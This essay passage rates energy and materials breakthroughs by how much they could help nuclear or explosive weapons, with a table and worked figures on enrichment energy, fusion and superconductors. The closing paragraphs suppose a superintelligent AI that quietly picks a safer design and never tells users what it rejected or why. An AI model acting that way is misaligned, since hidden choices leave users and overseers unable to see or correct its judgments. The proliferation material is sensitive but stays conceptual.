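1. **Material.** Does it make or need fissile material or tritium?
2. **Cost.** Does it make a known weapons step cheaper?
3. **Concealment.** Does it make that step harder to detect?
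4. **Speed.** Does it raise the rate at which energy can be released?
5. **Method.** Does it teach a method that people could transfer to weapons work?

The material question comes first because fissile material is still the main barrier to a first bomb. Cost and concealment are separate questions because a government may accept an expensive method if inspectors are unlikely to find it. Speed distinguishes an explosive from a fuel. The method question is the closest to Nielsen's concern, and the reply depends on a breakthrough's form as well as its subject. The reply may be "no" for a list of a new alloy's ingredients but "yes" for the computer program that found the alloy.

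Each question is about what a breakthrough would add, so a "yes" counts for little if the recipients can already do the same thing. Adding up the yeses would be a mistake because it would give a breakthrough that yields plutonium the same weight as one that slightly improves a fuse.

The questions also leave out ordinary military usefulness, such as a lighter battery that could make a better drone, because they concern only nuclear and explosive weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* distinguishes an older, strategic sense of "dual use," which contrasts military and civilian uses, from a newer moral one, which contrasts harmful and benign uses. Some military uses are benign, such as treating soldiers for post-traumatic stress. Nearly everything an army buys is dual-use in the older sense, including solar panels and batteries.

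| Breakthrough | Questions with a "yes" | Overlap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | None | Very low | Weapons programmes do not lack electricity, and no weapons step depends on absorbing sunlight |
| Geothermal drilling | Concealment, slightly | Very low | A borehole is too narrow to hold a plant, though cheaper tunnelling would be more useful |
| Grid batteries | Speed, slightly | Low | Cells store less energy than TNT, and designers try to slow its release |
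| Catalysts | Cost, for a few reactions | Low for most | A catalyst speeds up particular reactions, and few of them matter to weapons |
| High-temperature superconductors | Material, through fusion | Low to moderate | Stronger magnets bring compact fusion plants closer |
| Medical isotopes | Material or method, for some processes | Ranges from protective to moderate | Some processes replace highly enriched uranium, while others need strong neutron sources or new separation methods |
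| High-power lasers | Cost, concealment and method, for some types | Low to high | Welding lasers add little, but finely tuned ones could enrich uranium |
| Fusion plants | Material | Moderate | They use tritium, and their neutrons could breed plutonium, but they are conspicuous and suppliers can set conditions |
| Advanced reactors | Material and cost | Moderate to high | They make plutonium, and some need HALEU, but governments can license and inspect them |
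| Enrichment | Material, cost, concealment and method | High | It produces fissile material directly |

All the placements are judgements. Those for enrichment, lasers, reactors and fusion draw on published work on proliferation, including Snyder's model of a laser plant, the HALEU dispute, and Glaser and Goldston's work. The others are less certain because they rest only on physics and on what past weapons programmes lacked.

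Catalysts differ in their military uses, so a single label for the field can mislead. Before the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber found how to use a catalyst to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. His process made cheap fertiliser possible and let Germany keep making explosives after the British navy cut off its imports of Chilean nitrates. A similar breakthrough today would have a much smaller military effect because ammonia is already cheap and widely available, and a catalyst for fuel cells would have almost no military effect. But nuclear exporters already control one family of platinum catalysts, which can help to recover tritium or make heavy water, a deuterium-rich water that some reactors use. Someone answering questions about catalysts could therefore treat most of them as harmless and look harder at those about hydrogen isotopes.

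The same applies to lasers and medical isotopes. A cheaper laser for cutting steel needs power, while isotope separation also needs very precise control of the laser's frequency. For medical isotopes, the answerer could favor a process that needs neither highly enriched uranium nor a new separation method.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance if it is cold enough. Even high-temperature superconductors need cooling, often to about −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A superconductor that worked at room temperature, and that factories could make into wire, would cut losses in power lines and make hospital scanners cheaper. Neither use contributes much to weapons, and the main link between superconductors and weapons is through fusion.

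A magnetic fusion plant holds its fuel in place with a magnetic field B, and the pressure the field can hold rises with B². The fusion power from each cubic metre depends on the square of the fuel's pressure, so at a fixed ratio of fuel pressure to magnetic pressure

power per cubic metre ∝ B⁴.

Doubling the magnetic field gives sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, so a plant with stronger magnets can be much smaller. The compact ARC-class design, which Ball and colleagues found could breed plutonium within months, depends on such magnets.

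A better superconductor would bring fusion plants closer, but developers would still need a wall that survives the neutrons, a working tritium cycle, a blanket and permission to build. Governments could set conditions at any of those stages, including inspections of the blanket. It would be unreasonable to withhold a material useful in hospitals and power grids because of a plutonium risk that regulators can address many years later.

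Hidden fusion devices are harder to predict. The smallest device that Glaser and Goldston thought suitable would draw about 40 megawatts. Better magnets might allow a smaller machine that draws less, but even a tenfold cut would leave 4 megawatts. That is more than a hundred times what a modern centrifuge plant would draw to make a weapon's worth of enriched uranium in a year. The device would also still leak tritium, and a government that could build it could almost certainly build centrifuges.

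Superconducting coils can also release stored energy quickly, but they hold much less of it than the same volume of TNT. A magnetic field stores B²/2μ₀ of energy per cubic metre, where B is the field strength and μ₀ is a physical constant. At 20 tesla, a very strong field, that is about 160 megajoules, while a cubic metre of TNT holds about 6,900 at the 4.2 megajoules per kilogram used to define bomb yields. A magnet also pushes outward on its own windings, so the energy stored per kilogram of supporting structure cannot exceed σ/ρ, the structure's strength divided by its density. The same ratio limits flywheels, and a better superconductor does not raise it. For a strong steel it is about 125 kilojoules per kilogram, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for TNT.

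The method question is harder. If the answerer supplied a general theory of high-temperature superconductivity along with the material, that theory would have to explain how electrons behave when they interact strongly with one another, as they do in plutonium metal. In 2002, a team led from Los Alamos reported a plutonium compound that becomes superconducting at about 18 degrees above absolute zero. Weapons laboratories want to predict how plutonium behaves as it ages, and a better theory could help them.

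That help would go mainly to countries that already have plutonium and experts who study it, so it would affect vertical proliferation more than horizontal. The theory would also be one of the great results in physics, with uses far beyond weapons. Releasing the recipe for a good wire and holding the general theory for review seems a sensible compromise. But holding back the theory would be a real loss to science, and researchers might work it out anyway from enough examples of materials that worked.

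### Cheap, abundant energy

Every industrial process uses energy, so a breakthrough that made energy almost free would help all of them, including those that make weapons material. At first sight, this is the worst case for the five questions, because the answer to the cost question is "yes" for every energy-intensive step.

The savings are small where they matter most. One example assumes 6,000 SWU, enough to make 30 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

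| Method | Electricity for one weapon's worth | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuges | 300,000 kWh | $15,000 |
| Old gaseous diffusion | 15 million kWh | $750,000 |

Free electricity would save a centrifuge programme about $15,000. Diffusion uses fifty times as much electricity, but the saving would still be under a million dollars, far less than the cost of building the plant. Nielsen noted that the energy in the bomb itself is also cheap. Weapons programmes spend their money on factories and skilled staff.

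Free electricity would help inefficient methods most. Glaser and Goldston's small fusion device would use about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing some $17 million, to make less than half a significant quantity of plutonium. Free electricity would remove that cost but make the rest of the project no easier. Nearly all the electricity would still end up as heat that thermal sensors can detect. However, if cheap power led to many more factories and data centres with similar loads, inspectors would have more sites to rule out, which could make concealment slightly easier.

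Cheap energy would also lower the price of energy-intensive goods. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 70 cents at the same price. Armies would benefit along with everyone else, and conventional munitions might become slightly cheaper, but no substance would release its energy any faster.

More energy does not necessarily mean more destruction. Nielsen uses fire as an example of an outcome much larger than its cause. One person with a match can start a blaze that does millions of dollars of damage, because the energy is already stored in the buildings and trees. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Putting more power through the grid does not create that kind of hazard by itself, although storing a great deal of energy in one place can.

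The weapons overlap of an energy technology depends more on the source of the energy than on its price. Sunlight and hot rock can supply abundant power without neutrons or fuel factories, whereas breeder reactors would also produce plutonium. Sandbrink and colleagues call a technology a substitute if it offers similar benefits to another with less risk, and cheap solar power with cheap storage could be a substitute for part of the nuclear fuel cycle. Fewer countries would need enrichment plants, and a government that insisted on building one would have a harder time explaining why. Two of the three possible motives Holdren gave for Iran's centrifuges were about fuel, and cheap alternatives would have made both less plausible.

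Two political effects work against this. A country that never built reactors would avoid the monitoring that, in Miller's view, makes a weapons effort easier to expose. A country that made all its own energy would also be harder to pressure, since nobody could cut off its oil. For most countries, though, losing the excuse for enrichment probably matters more than these effects, because the typical state with no reactors has no weapons programme either.

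Extreme abundance might create dangers that are unrelated to bombs and that the five questions would not reveal. Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities includes a profitable process that harms the whole world and is hard to regulate. If energy were almost free, small groups could afford projects that only governments can afford now, such as altering the climate.

### Uses that nobody has foreseen

The table can only include uses that somebody has thought of. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would not add to the yield. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Nielsen uses the test as an example of outstanding scientists missing a dangerous possibility in their own field. Those scientists were working on a weapon,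 and someone assessing a new catalyst would have much less reason to notice a similar danger.

The table also judges breakthroughs one at a time, but Nielsen points out that discoveries that are only mildly worrying on their own can combine into something much worse. Stronger magnets and a molten salt that handles heat well each carry little risk, but combining them in a compact fusion plant gives the design that worried Ball and colleagues, because uranium dissolves in the salt. An assessor would have to reconsider earlier ratings whenever a new breakthrough arrived.

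Placements can also become out of date. Nielsen notes that a technology's danger depends on its context and on the order in which things arrive. For example, a missile shield has different effects before and after several countries have long-range missiles. High-power lasers would move up the table, towards solar cells, if inspectors learned to find laser enrichment plants, and down if a working design leaked.

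Experts may also disagree about what a technology is for. When Nielsen asked people about brain–computer interfaces, some said they were obviously protective and others said they were obviously dangerous. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different backgrounds, which would suit this table too. He suspects that economists have little sense of the power hidden in the physical world, and that physicists often have a poor grasp of scarcity. A panel of only physicists might therefore overrate an elegant new principle, and one of only economists might be too sure that expensive things stay expensive.

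A superintelligent answerer would not have all these limits. It might know of a weapons use for a solar material that no person had imagined, in which case human assessors would put the material in the safest row when it belonged in the most dangerous. The answerer could apply the five questions itself, but if it then refused to design a solar cell, weapons scientists would learn which material to study.

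The AI could avoid this by offering a different solar cell. Nielsen argues that so many technologies are possible that people will never invent more than a tiny fraction of them, however long they search. A civilian problem therefore probably has many good solutions, and the AI could pick one with no weapons use and never mention the rest. This would not work for enrichment, where the useful product is itself the problem. Elsewhere the substitute would perform slightly worse, and users would have to accept it without knowing what the AI had rejected or why. Anyone who audited the choice would have to learn about the dangerous options, so auditors would become the most valuable targets for spies.
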